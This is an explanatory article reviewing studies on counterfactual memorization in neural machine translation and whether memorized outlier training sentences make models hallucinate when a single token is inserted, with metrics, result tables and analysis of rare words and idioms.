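# Do memorized outlier sentences make neural models hallucinate when the input is slightly changed?

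## What do memorization and hallucination under perturbation mean?

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network trained on pairs of source sentences and their translations. NMT systems usually produce fluent text, but occasionally that text has nothing to do with the source sentence, which researchers call a hallucination. Some hallucinations appear only after a tiny change to the input. For example, a model may translate a sentence acceptably, but when one common word is added to the front, the new translation shares almost nothing with the old one. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) reports that models hallucinated in this way far more often on the training sentences they had memorized most than on randomly chosen ones. The meaning of that result depends on the technical definitions of "memorized" and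 "hallucination", which differ from everyday use.

### Translation models and overlap scores

An NMT model writes a translation one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns every possible next token a probability that depends on the source sentence and the tokens already written. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) expresses this as P(y_t | x, y_1:t−1), where x is the source sentence, y_t the next token and y_1:t−1 the translation so far. Because the probability depends partly on the translation so far, a model can in principle continue its own output fluently while the source has little influence. The simplest way to pick tokens is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable one each time. Beam search keeps several partial translations as it goes and chooses the highest-scoring complete one.

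Researchers judge an output automatically by measuring how much it overlaps with a reference, usually a human translation. BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words, and chrF counts matching sequences of characters. Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the new proposal" and the model writes "the committee rejects the new proposals". Four of the six words match, as do two of the five word pairs ("the committee" and "the new"), but no three-word sequence does. BLEU multiplies its four levels together, so this sentence scores zero unless the software smooths the empty counts. chrF gives more credit for near matches, since all six three-letter sequences in "proposal" also appear in "proposals". Both scores run from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as percentages.

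### Counterfactual memorization

A training sentence counts as memorized, in the sense that matters here, if a model reproduces its translation well when the sentence was in the training data and badly when it was not. This is counterfactual memorization, and the estimated score of one sentence is its memorization value:

memorization value = average score of models trained with the sentence − average score of models trained without it

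Suppose someone trains ten models on different random portions of a corpus, and six of those portions include a certain sentence. The six models trained on it reach an average chrF of 0.95 on that sentence, while the other four average 0.20. The memorization value is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, which is high.

The score of 0.95 alone would have shown very little, because a model that has learned the language pair well may translate a sentence well without ever training on it. Saunders (2022), in *Issue #172*, a post on the blog of the translation company RWS, explains that if models trained with and without a sentence translate it alike, they have probably not memorized it. *Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023) includes two English–Dutch pairs that illustrate the difference. The first is an instruction to leave a few empty rows and columns beside some values, with a nearly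 word-for-word Dutch translation. Models trained on it score 0.85 and models trained without it score 0.55, so its memorization value is 0.30. The second is a sentence about having a little adventure up in Alaska, whose Dutch version says only that "we" were in Alaska. Models trained on it score 0.80 and models trained without it score 0.22, so its memorization value is 0.58. General knowledge of Dutch helps a model considerably with the first translation, but it gives the model no reason to leave out the adventure in the second, so a model has to learn that omission from the pair itself.

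Computing the measure directly would be impractical. A corpus of 100,000 sentence pairs would require one training run on the full corpus and 100,000 more, each leaving out a different pair. Feldman and Zhang, who developed the estimator in 2020 for classification problems, instead trained each model on a random subset. Each run leaves out many examples, and each example is included in some runs and left out of others, so a small number of runs yields estimates for the whole corpus. The estimates are noisy because the models trained without a given sentence also lack many other sentences, and only averaging over several models removes the effect of those. If only one model out of ten omitted the sentence, the second term of the subtraction depends on a single training run.

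Translation also needs a different score from classification, where an answer is right or wrong. Raunak and colleagues replaced accuracy with chrF or BLEU. Dankers and colleagues mainly used the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of the reference translation. If a two-token translation has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Without the root, sentences would score near zero just for being long.

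Memorized sentences are easy to confuse with outlier sentences, those unlike most others in wording, structure or translation. An outlier need not be memorized, because a model may simply fail to learn it. Dankers and colleagues give the example of an English sentence that describes the last two years of the speaker's life as "one big lie", where the Dutch reference has mistaken "lie" for "life". Even models trained on this pair score only 0.28, against 0.14 for the others, which leaves a memorization value of 0.14. (A separate measure, extractive memorization, concerns models that output the exact training translation after receiving only part of the source sentence.)

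### Why a good model might have to memorize

Machine-learning researchers traditionally associated memorization with overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in the training data that do not recur elsewhere. In 2020 Vitaly Feldman argued that on many kinds of natural data, a model needs to memorize to be as accurate as possible. Raunak and colleagues based their hypothesis on this argument.

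It starts from the long tail, the many rare kinds of example that together make up a large share of natural data. Suppose there are 20,000 rare kinds of sentence and each makes up one in 100,000 sentences, so together they make up a fifth of all text. In a training set of 100,000 sentences, each kind will appear once on average, and about 7,400 kinds will appear exactly once. For each of those kinds, the model has only that one sentence to learn from. The patterns it learns from common sentences don't produce the right answer, so a model does badly on the sentence unless it trains on it and fits it in particular, which is counterfactual memorization as defined above.

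New text will contain other sentences of the same kinds. Where they resemble the memorized one, the model can reuse what it learned from it, which raises its accuracy on unseen sentences. In the example, the 7,400 kinds make up about 7.4% of new text, and a training method that fitted only well-supported patterns would lose much of the possible gain on them. Some of the lone sentences will be errors, or oddities with no relatives. These can't be identified from a single example, but if the tail is heavy enough, fitting all the lone sentences improves accuracy on average.

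The argument is weaker for translation than for classification. A model that memorizes the label of one rare bird photograph can use the same label for other photographs of that species. But a new sentence needs its own translation, so the model can reuse only part of a memorized one, perhaps a technical term or an idiom.

The long-tail argument is about accuracy and does not by itself imply that memorized sentences are fragile. If anything, it relies on some robustness, because memorizing a representative example helps only if the model then handles similar inputs better, and a sentence with one extra word at the front is about as similar as an input can be. Still, a model might improve on most sentences similar to a memorized one and fail on a few altered copies of it. Linking the long tail to hallucinations therefore requires experimental evidence about what happens close to a memorized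 example.

### One inserted token

The experiments on small input changes began with *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), a Google study that later papers cite as Lee and colleagues, after co-author Katherine Lee. It described a simple search for inputs that make a model produce translations "completely untethered from the source material", and found that many common variants of the NMT architecture were susceptible.

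The set-up and the rates below come from *Hallucination*, an online summary of the study. The main model was a small version of Google's GNMT system, built from LSTM layers, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step. It had one bidirectional layer to encode the source sentence, two layers to generate the translation, and an attention mechanism that weights the source tokens at each step. The model was tested on German-to-English translation, using sentences from the 2016 test set of WMT, an annual translation competition. The search had three steps.

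1. The model translates the unaltered sentence. The researchers compare the result with the reference and discard the sentence if the overlap score is 0.09 or lower, since a translation that was poor from the start cannot show a collapse.
2. They insert one token, at the beginning of the sentence, at the end, next to the end, or at a random place in the middle. The token comes from the 100 most common, the 100 least common, 100 drawn from the rest of the vocabulary, or punctuation marks.
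3. The model translates the altered sentence. If the new translation's overlap score is 0.01 or lower, it counts as a hallucination.

The search produced hallucinations for 73% of the sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. These figures count every sentence for which the search succeeded, so the chance that one random extra word ruins a translation may be a good deal smaller. A larger vocabulary of word pieces also lowered the rate. A small Transformer, the attention-based architecture used in nearly all later translation models, hallucinated about 15% of the time. It had only two layers and a BLEU score of 17.5, slightly below the LSTM systems, so this result is weak evidence of how full-sized Transformers behave.

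The evidence on where to insert the token is inconsistent. Raunak and colleagues read the 2018 results as showing that the first position triggers hallucinations most reliably, and inserted their own tokens only there. *Hallucination* agrees in one passage but says in another that insertions at the beginning cause the fewest hallucinations.

The overlap score in the search is an adjusted BLEU that looks only at single words and word pairs. This avoids the zeros that ordinary BLEU assigns to decent sentences that lack longer matching phrases. However, reports of the weights differ. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that the 2018 study used weights of 0.8 for words and 0.2 for pairs, whereas *Hallucination* gives 1.0 and 0.8. With the first set, the score is the share of matching words to the power 0.8 times the share of matching pairs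 to the power 0.2, and the committee sentence above scores 0.60. The choice can matter near the threshold. A ten-word output that shares only two adjacent words with a ten-word reference scores 0.18 with the first weights and 0.03 with the second used as plain exponents. It would count as an acceptable translation under the first weights, which set a low bar, but not under the second. Results within one study can still be compared if the formula stays the same, but hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare.

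One of several remedies that Agarwal and colleagues tried, data augmentation, significantly reduced hallucinations. They added a perturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set. According to *Hallucination*, this protected against perturbations with the token types and positions that the added copies had covered. The researchers also found signs of trouble in the attention weights and in the stability of the decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation. Their attempts to base a remedy on decoder instability were inconclusive, as Raunak and colleagues point out, and it remained unclear why perturbation causes hallucinations for some sentences but not others.

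### Hallucinations without a perturbation

The 2018 procedure defines a hallucination by comparing the same model's outputs before and after the input is changed. Raunak and colleagues named this hallucination under perturbation and distinguished it from natural hallucination, where the model produces a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered input. They divide natural hallucinations into detached ones, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, and oscillatory ones, which repeat the same phrases. In one detached example, the translation of a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". In an oscillatory example, a sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas becomes a string of clauses about where "the us" has been. They left out two failures that the 2018 study had also counted, outputs that break off early and outputs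 that copy the source.

A program can detect a hallucination under perturbation by comparing the outputs from before and after the change. Inserting a word may legitimately change the translation a little, and inserting "not" may reverse its meaning, but most of the other words should stay the same, so near-zero overlap is good evidence of a hallucination. A natural hallucination has no earlier output to compare with, so people usually have to judge it themselves, which is slow. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* instead uses the adjusted BLEU between the output and the reference translation, with the same cut-off of 0.01. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* sets its cut-off at 10 on the hundred-point scale, ten times as high. With either cut-off, a loose reference can make a correct translation look like a hallucination.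 Dankers and colleagues found "It's a long story" paired with an Italian sentence that means "It takes too long to explain", and a faithful Italian translation could easily share few or no words with that sentence.

### Two claims about memorization

The idea that memorization leads to hallucinations can mean two things. The narrower claim is that a model is more likely to hallucinate when someone perturbs a memorized training sentence than when they perturb other training sentences. Researchers can test this on one trained model by applying the same insertions to memorized and other sentences and counting the hallucinations. The broader claim is that training on memorized sentences makes a model more prone to hallucinate in general, including on text outside its training data. Testing this requires at least two models, one trained with the memorized sentences and one with other sentences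 in their place, and a common set of inputs from outside the training data.

Either claim could be true without the other. A model might hallucinate on altered copies of a few thousand memorized sentences and be stable on all other input. This would rarely affect users, who seldom type in a training sentence with one word added. The broader claim matters more in practice, because it would suggest removing the memorized sentences from the training data. If Feldman's argument holds for translation, removing them would also make the model worse at some rare kinds of text, because some of those sentences are the only examples it can learn from.

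## What happened when the most memorized sentences were perturbed?

Raunak and colleagues hypothesized that the sentences a translation model has memorized are the ones most likely to produce hallucinations when perturbed. To test this, they estimated how strongly models had memorized each sentence in a training corpus, then made the same small changes to the 100 most memorized sentences and to 100 others.

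### Finding the memorized sentences

Raunak and colleagues trained ten models to translate from German to English, each on a different random subset of about 101,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT 2014, a collection of about 160,000 pairs from transcribed talks. The models were otherwise identical six-layer Transformers with 42 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they worked on lowercased text with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces. The researchers kept the version of each model with the best BLEU score on a separate validation set.

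On average, about six of the ten models trained on each sentence and about four did not. The split varied by chance, and Raunak and colleagues kept only sentences that at least two models had not trained on. If the subsets were independent random draws, this rule removed about 7% of the corpus and left roughly 149,000 sentences.

The memorized set was the 100 sentences with the highest memorization values, about one sentence in 1,500. With chrF as the score, the cut-off was around 0.6. The random set was 100 sentences drawn from the rest. Raunak and colleagues did not pick these for low memorization, and the examples they list from below the top 100 have values from 0 to 0.5, so models may have partly memorized some of the random sentences too.

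The researchers ranked the corpus in three ways, using chrF, BLEU and exact match as the score in the memorization value. Exact match is 1 if the output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, which makes it the closest equivalent to accuracy in classification. They considered measures of similar meaning, such as BERTScore, but judged that overlap of words or characters is a stronger sign of memorization. A model that has never trained on a sentence may still paraphrase its reference well, and scoring that paraphrase highly would hide part of the gap between models that had trained on the sentence and models that had not.

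The choice among chrF, BLEU and exact match affected only which sentences entered the memorized set. Raunak and colleagues always identified hallucinations using the adjusted BLEU from the 2018 study.

### The perturbation test

Agarwal and colleagues had tried inserting several types of token in several positions. Raunak and colleagues ran a narrower version of that search, inserting tokens only at the front of the sentence. They inserted whole words before the software split the text into word pieces, so a model never received an isolated fragment. They sampled 30 tokens at random from the 100 most common in the training corpus to keep the perturbations as plausible as possible. The paper does not list the 30, but the most common tokens in German text are mostly punctuation marks and small words such as "und" ("and") and "die" ("the"). Adding "und" to the front of a German sentence barely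 changes its meaning.

The researchers used the same steps and cut-offs as the 2018 search. They kept a sentence if the model's translation of the unaltered version had an adjusted BLEU above 0.09 against the reference. They then added each of the 30 tokens to the front of the sentence in turn, and counted a hallucination whenever the new output scored below 0.01 against the model's earlier output. The 0.09 filter is meant to remove only sentences that the model translated badly before the change, since poor translations in the 2018 study tended to score no higher than that, according to *Hallucination*.

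The two cut-offs are far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reference is "we cross the river on foot" and the model translates the unaltered sentence as "we cross the river by foot". Five of the six words match, and so do three of the five word pairs. With the weights that *Hallucination* gives, 1.0 for words and 0.8 for pairs, used as plain exponents, the adjusted BLEU is 0.55, so the sentence passes the filter easily. The researchers then add "und" to the input. If the model writes "and we cross the river by foot", the score against the earlier output is 0.74, and the new output does not count as a hallucination. If it writes "the committee meets on monday", the two outputs share the word "the" but no word pair, so without smoothing the score is zero and the new output counts as a hallucination. A translation that became clumsy or partly wrong would usually keep a few word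 pairs and would not count.

The memorized and random sentences received the same kind of perturbation. The inserted words were not chosen to make the model fail on a particular sentence, and they were no stranger or more numerous in the memorized set. Only the choice of sentences was targeted. A large difference between the sets must therefore come from the sentences and how the model handles them, though memorized sentences may differ from random ones in more than memorization.

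### The hallucination counts

Raunak and colleagues counted hallucinations in two ways. The unique count is the number of sentences, out of 100 in each set, for which at least one of the 30 insertions caused a hallucination. The total count is the number of insertions that caused one, out of 3,000 per set (100 sentences times 30 tokens). The percentages in the last column below are shares of that 3,000.

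| Score used to measure memorization | Set | Sentences with a hallucination (of 100) | Total hallucinations | Share of 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Memorized | 51 | 431 | 14.4% |
| chrF | Random | 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| BLEU | Memorized | 42 | 180 | 6.0% |
| BLEU | Random | 2 | 2 | 0.07% |
| Exact match | Memorized | 8 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Exact match | Random | 4 | 5 | 0.17% |

With the chrF ranking, about half of the memorized sentences produced a hallucination for at least one of the 30 tokens, compared with 1 of the 100 random sentences. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference between two sets of 100. The results were similar with the BLEU ranking, where 42 memorized sentences and 2 random ones produced hallucinations.

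The total counts show a larger difference than the unique counts, but they need more careful interpretation. Saunders correctly summarizes the chrF result as several hundred hallucinations for the memorized sentences against one or two for the random ones. However, the 431 hallucinations for the memorized set all come from 51 sentences, each of which failed on 8.5 of the 30 tokens on average. These failures are not independent, since a sentence that hallucinates with "und" may well do so with "die" too. The unique count is therefore the safer basis for comparing the sets.

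Memorized sentences were far more likely than random ones to produce hallucinations, but inserting a single common word at the front usually left the translation at least partly intact. Among the 51 memorized sentences that produced any hallucinations, about 70% of the insertions did not cause one. Across the whole memorized set, at least 85% of the 3,000 possible trials ended without a hallucination.

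All these percentages are minimum rates, because sentences that failed the first filter received no insertions and the paper does not report how many there were. If only 80 of the memorized sentences had passed, there would have been 2,400 trials and the chrF rate would be 18.0% instead of 14.4%. Unequal losses could slightly distort the difference between the two sets but could hardly account for it. If half of the random sentences had dropped out, one hallucination in the remaining 1,500 trials would still be a rate of 0.07%.

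The random sets also give an idea of how stable the translations of ordinary training sentences were. The three random counts differ, so Raunak and colleagues presumably drew a new random set for each ranking. Across the three sets, 7 of 300 sentences (2.3%) produced a hallucination. This is much lower than the roughly 15% for the small Transformer in the 2018 study, but that model was weaker, and its test used unseen sentences and more varied insertions.

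### Why exact match gives a weaker result

The exact-match ranking supports the hypothesis much less strongly. The model hallucinated on eight memorized sentences and four random ones. If 12 fragile sentences were divided between two sets of 100 by chance, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would happen about 37% of the time. The memorized set also produced more hallucinations in total, 30 compared with 5, but a few very fragile sentences could account for most of that gap.

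Raunak and colleagues observe that the differences shrink as the score used to measure memorization becomes coarser. A made-up example suggests why. Suppose the reference translation is "we have to start again". Every model trained on this sentence pair outputs the reference exactly, and every other model writes "we need to start again". Under exact match, the first group scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the sentence has the highest possible memorization value. Under chrF, the second group scores about 0.65, so the value is only 0.35 and the sentence is far from the top 100. The models that weren't trained on the pair already translate the sentence correctly, so there is little reason to expect the sentence to be fragile.

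The top 100 sentences by exact match may include many that models handle well from general knowledge and have only learned to word in a certain way. The chrF ranking selects sentences for which training on the pair changed most of the output. The exact-match result may be weak because hallucinations go together with strong memorization, which exact match detects poorly. The counts do not prove this explanation, but they do show that the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures memorization.

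### Which model did they perturb?

Raunak and colleagues describe the model they tested only as an "NMT model". It could have been one or several of the ten models trained on subsets, or a model trained on all 160,000 pairs, like the baseline they trained for a separate experiment with corrupted training data. They also don't specify whether the model used greedy decoding or beam search, a choice that changed the hallucination rate considerably in 2018. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for both details in the datasets and code released with the paper.

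It matters which model was tested because the memorization value is an average over several models, while a hallucination occurs in one. A model trained on the full corpus would have seen every sentence in both sets. Any one of the ten subset models would, on average, have been trained without a little under 40 of the 100 memorized sentences. A high memorization value means that models not trained on a sentence tend to translate it badly. Some of these sentences would therefore fail the 0.09 filter, but others might pass with a weak translation that one extra word could easily disrupt. If the model hallucinated on one of those, it would be hallucinating on a sentence it had never learned, which is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis.

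This could not account for the whole chrF result. If the researchers perturbed the inputs to one subset model, and all of the roughly 40 sentences missing from its training data caused hallucinations, then at least 11 or so of the roughly 60 sentences in its training data would also have caused them, since 51 did in total. That is nearly one in five, against one in a hundred for the random set. The difference would be real but much smaller than in the headline figures. If the counts instead combined several models, there would have been more than 3,000 trials per set, and the percentages in the table would be too high for both sets.

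### Checks on the threshold and the estimates

After comparing the top 100 sentences with the rest, Raunak and colleagues tested how hallucinations change across the range of memorization values. Using the BLEU ranking, they raised the minimum value for selecting a sentence from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and perturbed sentences from each pool. The unique and total hallucination counts both kept increasing as the minimum rose. Raunak and colleagues describe this as a strong positive correlation between memorization and the frequency of hallucinations.

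The steady rise makes it unlikely that the main result depended on one lucky choice of cut-off. It is weaker evidence about moderately memorized sentences, because each pool also contains all the more strongly memorized ones. Suppose only the 50 sentences with values above 0.9 ever caused hallucinations. A sample of 100 would include about five of them if drawn from 1,000 sentences with values above 0.5, and about 25 if drawn from 200 sentences with values above 0.8. The count of hallucinations would rise with the threshold even though no sentence below 0.9 caused any. Ruling this out would require testing separate bands, such as sentences with values between 0.4 and 0.5.

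The other check concerned noise in the memorization values. If only two models were trained without a sentence, two unusually bad translations are enough to give it a high value. Most such errors would put ordinary sentences into the memorized set, making it more like the random set and shrinking the difference between them. But some sentences may be translated very differently from one training run to the next, which makes them especially likely to get a high value by chance. A single model's output for these sentences may also change easily when the input changes. Noise could then produce a link between high values and hallucinations without any memorization.

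Raunak and colleagues repeated the comparison using only sentences that a minimum number of the ten models had been trained without. They raised this minimum in steps, so that the average over those models rested on more training runs. The large difference between the sets remained. When they required at least four such models, no sentence in the random set produced a hallucination. That requirement would keep about 86,000 sentences, a little over half of the corpus, if the subsets were independent random draws. The absence of hallucinations adds little by itself, since only two sentences in the random set had produced them before, and there could easily have been none by chance. More importantly, the gap did not close as the estimates improved, as it should have done if noisy values had caused it. Four training runs are still few, however, and both checks used only the BLEU ranking.

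The researchers also compared the model's attention weights on the two sets. For memorized sentences, the weights showed a pattern that earlier work had linked to hallucinated translations.

### What Raunak and colleagues concluded

They concluded that perturbing a memorized training sentence leads to a hallucination far more often than perturbing a "non-memorized" one. The counts for the chrF and BLEU rankings clearly support this as a description of the most memorized sentences in one small corpus. "Non-memorized" is slightly too strong for the comparison group, which was selected at random from the rest of the corpus and could include partly memorized sentences. If it did, and those sentences are somewhat fragile too, the measured difference would be smaller than the difference from truly unmemorized sentences.

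Raunak and colleagues also proposed two remedies for these hallucinations but tested neither. One is to find the memorized sentences with the same estimator and add similar training examples, so that the sentences are no longer rare. The other is to use training methods designed to prevent memorization, which they thought would probably also prevent hallucinations under perturbation. Testing them would have shown whether reducing memorization also reduces hallucinations. The comparison of the two sets shows only that the two tend to occur in the same sentences.

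The experiments used such a small corpus to limit computation. Ten training runs on 101,000 pairs process as much data as about six runs on the full 160,000, and a large translation corpus can contain tens of millions of pairs. Raunak and colleagues nevertheless expected in 2021 that their findings "should be directly applicable to larger-scale models as well", arguing that a larger corpus still has a long tail. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and many are rare. A corpus ten times as large repeats the old words more often but also adds new rare ones, so by Feldman's theory, a model trained on it would still have to memorize. They added that other researchers had already reported both hallucinations under perturbation and natural hallucinations in large systems.

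That argument is a reason to expect larger models to memorize, and the earlier reports show that such models hallucinate, but neither shows that they hallucinate mainly on the sentences they memorized. A model trained on far more text might memorize a technical term or an unusual phrase and still handle an extra word at the start of the sentence, because it has learned from many other sentences that such a word usually matters little.

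## Are the memorized sentences really rare or idiomatic?

Raunak and colleagues said their memorized sentences came from the long tail, but they did not measure how unusual the sentences were. A sentence can be an outlier because of rare words, an odd structure or an odd translation, and each might make it fragile for a different reason.

### Examples by memorization value

Raunak and colleagues list five sentence pairs from the top 100 of the chrF ranking and five ranked lower. The table shows all five from the top 100 and four of the others, with the German source translated literally into English.

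| Memorization value | English reference | German source, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble. | mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam (roughly "yum") |
| 0.82 | they insisted that i was lying. | woman: they insisted i was lying |
| 0.69 | move. no. move. no. | move! no! move! no! move! no! |
| 0.65 | so 2^5 is 2 × 2 = 4, 8, 16, 32. | so 2^5 is: 2 × 2 = 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| 0.61 | even plus even gives you even. odd plus odd gives you even. | even plus even: even. odd plus odd: even |
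| 0.50 | we cross on aluminum ladders with safety ropes attached. | much the same |
| 0.25 | so, recolonization is really very slow. | much the same |
| 0.08 | it looks like the technological problem is solved. | and we had no idea where he was |
| 0.0 | they have the same brain, and the same eeg. | the same |

The top five sentences do look odd. Three consist largely of repeated words, another is a calculation, and the German text of the fifth begins with a speaker label. Some of the references are odd too: one leaves out the speaker label, one is missing a third of the dialogue, and "gobble" is an unexpected translation of "mjam". Rare vocabulary alone does not separate the two groups, since the sentence about aluminum ladders has a lower value than "they insisted that i was lying", which contains no rare words.

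Raunak and colleagues compared the groups only by eye. They thought the syntax looked different and left measurement to later work. They also left open whether memorized sentences resemble out-of-domain text, which is text unlike most of the training data. Saunders writes that high-value pairs tend to have "unusual structure, rare vocabulary, or idiomatic language", but the examples in her post come from the same paper, so her description is also based on reading a few sentences. None of the top five contains an idiom in the usual sense of a fixed phrase with a figurative meaning. These five may not be typical of the other 95, because authors often print their most striking examples.

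### Rare words and altered translations

Dankers, Titov and Hupkes measured these properties on a much larger scale, using a million English sentences, each with translations into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian, or five million pairs in all. For each language they trained 40 models on random halves of the data, so about 20 models had trained on any given pair and about 20 had not. Values from one group of 20 models correlated at 0.94 with values from the other 20, so random differences between training runs had little effect on the values.

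They then computed 28 features of each pair, such as its length and the frequency of its rarest word, and compared each feature with memorization using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two quantities rank the pairs in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the main results, including some from Dankers's doctoral thesis, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing* (2025), that are not in the 2023 paper. The first two columns of numbers are for the two averages whose difference is the memorization value.

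| Feature | Score of models trained with the pair | Score of models trained without it | Memorization value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rarest source word | −0.16 | 0.17 | −0.51 |
| Frequency of the rarest target word | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.46 |
| Splitting of source words into pieces | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Source length in words | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Number of times the translation recurs in the corpus | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.15 |

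The second row fits the long-tail argument well. Models that trained on a pair do about equally well whether its rarest target word is common or rare, but models that did not train on it do worse when the word is rare, so the gap between the two groups widens. How much the source words are split also partly measures rarity, because the software keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces. The last row concerns whole translations that occur more than once in the corpus, not words repeated within a sentence. Models can often produce such a translation without having trained on that pair.

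These correlations are moderate. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so the frequency of the rarest target word accounts for about a fifth of the variation in memorization values (0.46² = 0.21). The features also overlap, since a long sentence has more chances to contain a rare word, so their contributions cannot simply be added up. Dankers and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the memorization scores from all 28 features, and its predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the measured scores, which leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained.

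Some of the remainder comes from the translation. Dankers found that memorization values for the same English sentence in different target languages correlated at between 0.58 and 0.66, so the value depends considerably on the English sentence but not on that alone. Models can easily translate "Is this a hunting game?" into French without training on the pair, because the French reference is literal. The Dutch reference means only "Is this a game?", and models tend to reproduce it only if they have trained on it. "We need a viable suspect" has a literal Spanish reference, but its German reference leaves out "viable". Neither English sentence is rare or idiomatic, and both count as outliers only because of small omissions in their translations.

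Dankers and colleagues annotated 250 English–Dutch pairs by hand, spread evenly over the range of memorization values. Models memorized references that left something out more easily than ones that added something. One Dutch reference shortens "his beloved wife, Penny" to "Penny" and has a memorization value of 0.46. Another adds a word meaning "likewise" to a sentence about periods in the life of humanity, and its value is only 0.11. A likely reason is that every word of a shortened translation still corresponds to something in the source, whereas an added word does not. Changes of format could matter even more. An English sentence about people who "CONFUSE AUSTRIA WITH AUSTRALIA" has a Dutch reference in ordinary lower case with a different word order, and its value is 0.71. Loose paraphrases and inaccurate references had similar values, so the memorization value is a poor way to tell a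 free translation from a wrong one.

### Pairs too noisy to memorize

Dankers and colleagues found that the worst references do not have the highest memorization values, because models mostly failed to learn them at all, even by rote. In one pair, the English sentence is "She's not a child anymore" and the German means "You spoiled the child, Matthew", which probably belongs to a neighbouring line of dialogue. Even models that trained on this pair score low on it, so their scores differ little from those of models that did not. The correct Spanish translation of the same English sentence was easy for both groups.

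A broader measure gives the same result. The researchers translated each reference back into English and counted the edits needed to turn this translation into the original source. A large distance suggests a loose or wrong reference. The distance correlated at −0.49 with the score of models trained on the pair and at −0.56 with the score of models not trained on it. Both scores fall as the distance grows, so its correlation with their difference is much weaker, at 0.25. The highest memorization values tended to occur where source and target overlapped partly, rather than completely or hardly at all.

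The models had 100 passes through the data, well beyond the point where their performance levelled off. To learn the "Matthew" sentence, a model would have to assign a high probability to words that the source does not predict, while thousands of other pairs train it to follow the source. To learn an omission, it only has to make one exception to what it already does. The 2021 examples fit this explanation, since the reference about a "technological problem" is unrelated to its German source and has a memorization value of 0.08. A high memorization value therefore marks pairs that are unusual but still learnable, and a search for high values would miss many of the worst errors in a corpus.

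### Why the 2021 examples are so short

The 2021 examples are mostly short and repetitive, but in the 2023 data, longer sentences tend to have higher memorization values. The two studies used different scores, which probably explains part of the contrast. A value of 0.94 under chrF means that the outputs of models trained without the "gobble" sentence had an average overlap of at most 0.06 with its reference. Overlap can easily be this low for a repetitive sentence. If a model writes "yum, yum, yum, yum", repeating one unexpected word choice makes almost the whole output wrong.

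The probability score used by Dankers and colleagues is more lenient here, because the model is given the earlier reference tokens when it scores each new one. After the first "gobble" and a comma, even a model not trained on the sentence may assign a high probability to another "gobble". Suppose it gives the first one a probability of 0.001 and each of the seven remaining words and punctuation marks 0.8. The geometric mean is then about 0.35, so the memorization value cannot exceed 0.65.

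Dankers and colleagues also recomputed their English–Dutch values with BLEU. The new values correlated with the old ones at only 0.54, so the choice of score changes the ranking considerably. Most feature correlations weakened, and Dankers and colleagues name length as one of the clearest cases, but the pattern of positive and negative correlations remained. The type of score can therefore explain some of the contrast, but probably not all.

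Filtering is another difference. Dankers and colleagues kept only pairs in which less than half of each sentence was punctuation and neither side was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The "gobble" sentence, with four words and four punctuation marks, would have failed the first test, and the "move. no." pair would have failed the second, so sentences like these could hardly appear at the top of the 2023 ranking. When they repeated the analysis on a random, much noisier set of a million English–Dutch pairs, many more pairs had values close to 1, but length was still among the features most strongly related to memorization. Filtering therefore did not create the link with length, though it may explain why the strangest short sentences are missing.

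The two findings are also compatible in principle. The 2021 memorized set is a tiny part of its corpus, so a correlation of 0.26 across all sentences is weak evidence about it. In a long sentence, a model not trained on the pair will usually still get some words right, which keeps the overlap score well above zero and limits the memorization value. The average value could rise with length while the most extreme values belong to short sentences. Measuring the length and word frequencies of all 100 memorized sentences would show whether this happened.

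### Idioms

Idioms are an obvious candidate for memorization because their meaning does not follow from their words. Someone who knows "kick" and "bucket" cannot work out that "kick the bucket" means "die". A model therefore needs to memorize idioms, but it may not have done so. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, had existing translation models translate about 37,000 English sentences containing possible idioms into seven European languages. They counted a translation as word for word if it rendered at least one key word of the idiom literally. When the idiom had its figurative meaning, the models translated it word for word in 76% to 82% of cases, depending on the language. Some of those translations may be correct, because languages sometimes share an idiom, but the high rates suggest that the models had often not learned the figurative meaning.

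Dankers's thesis contains the most direct test. She returned to the five million pairs and picked out those whose English sentence contained an idiom, a proverb or a noun compound such as "elbow room", whose meaning can differ from that of its parts. She then compared them with other pairs of the same length. Sentences with such phrases scored lower than the comparison sentences whether or not the models had trained on them. Memorization values were clearly higher for sentences with noun compounds, but not for those with idioms or proverbs. The average differences were small, which is unsurprising because the score covers a whole sentence and the phrase is only a few words of it.

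The result for idioms depends somewhat on the score. Idioms are often translated freely, and a model that spreads its probability over several good paraphrases gets a low score for each. Dankers therefore repeated the English–Dutch comparison with a neural network that estimates translation quality and should be more sensitive to meaning. Under that score, sentences with idiomatic phrases had slightly higher memorization values than the comparison sentences. Idiomatic sentences may thus be a little more memorized than others, but as a group they are not strongly memorized.

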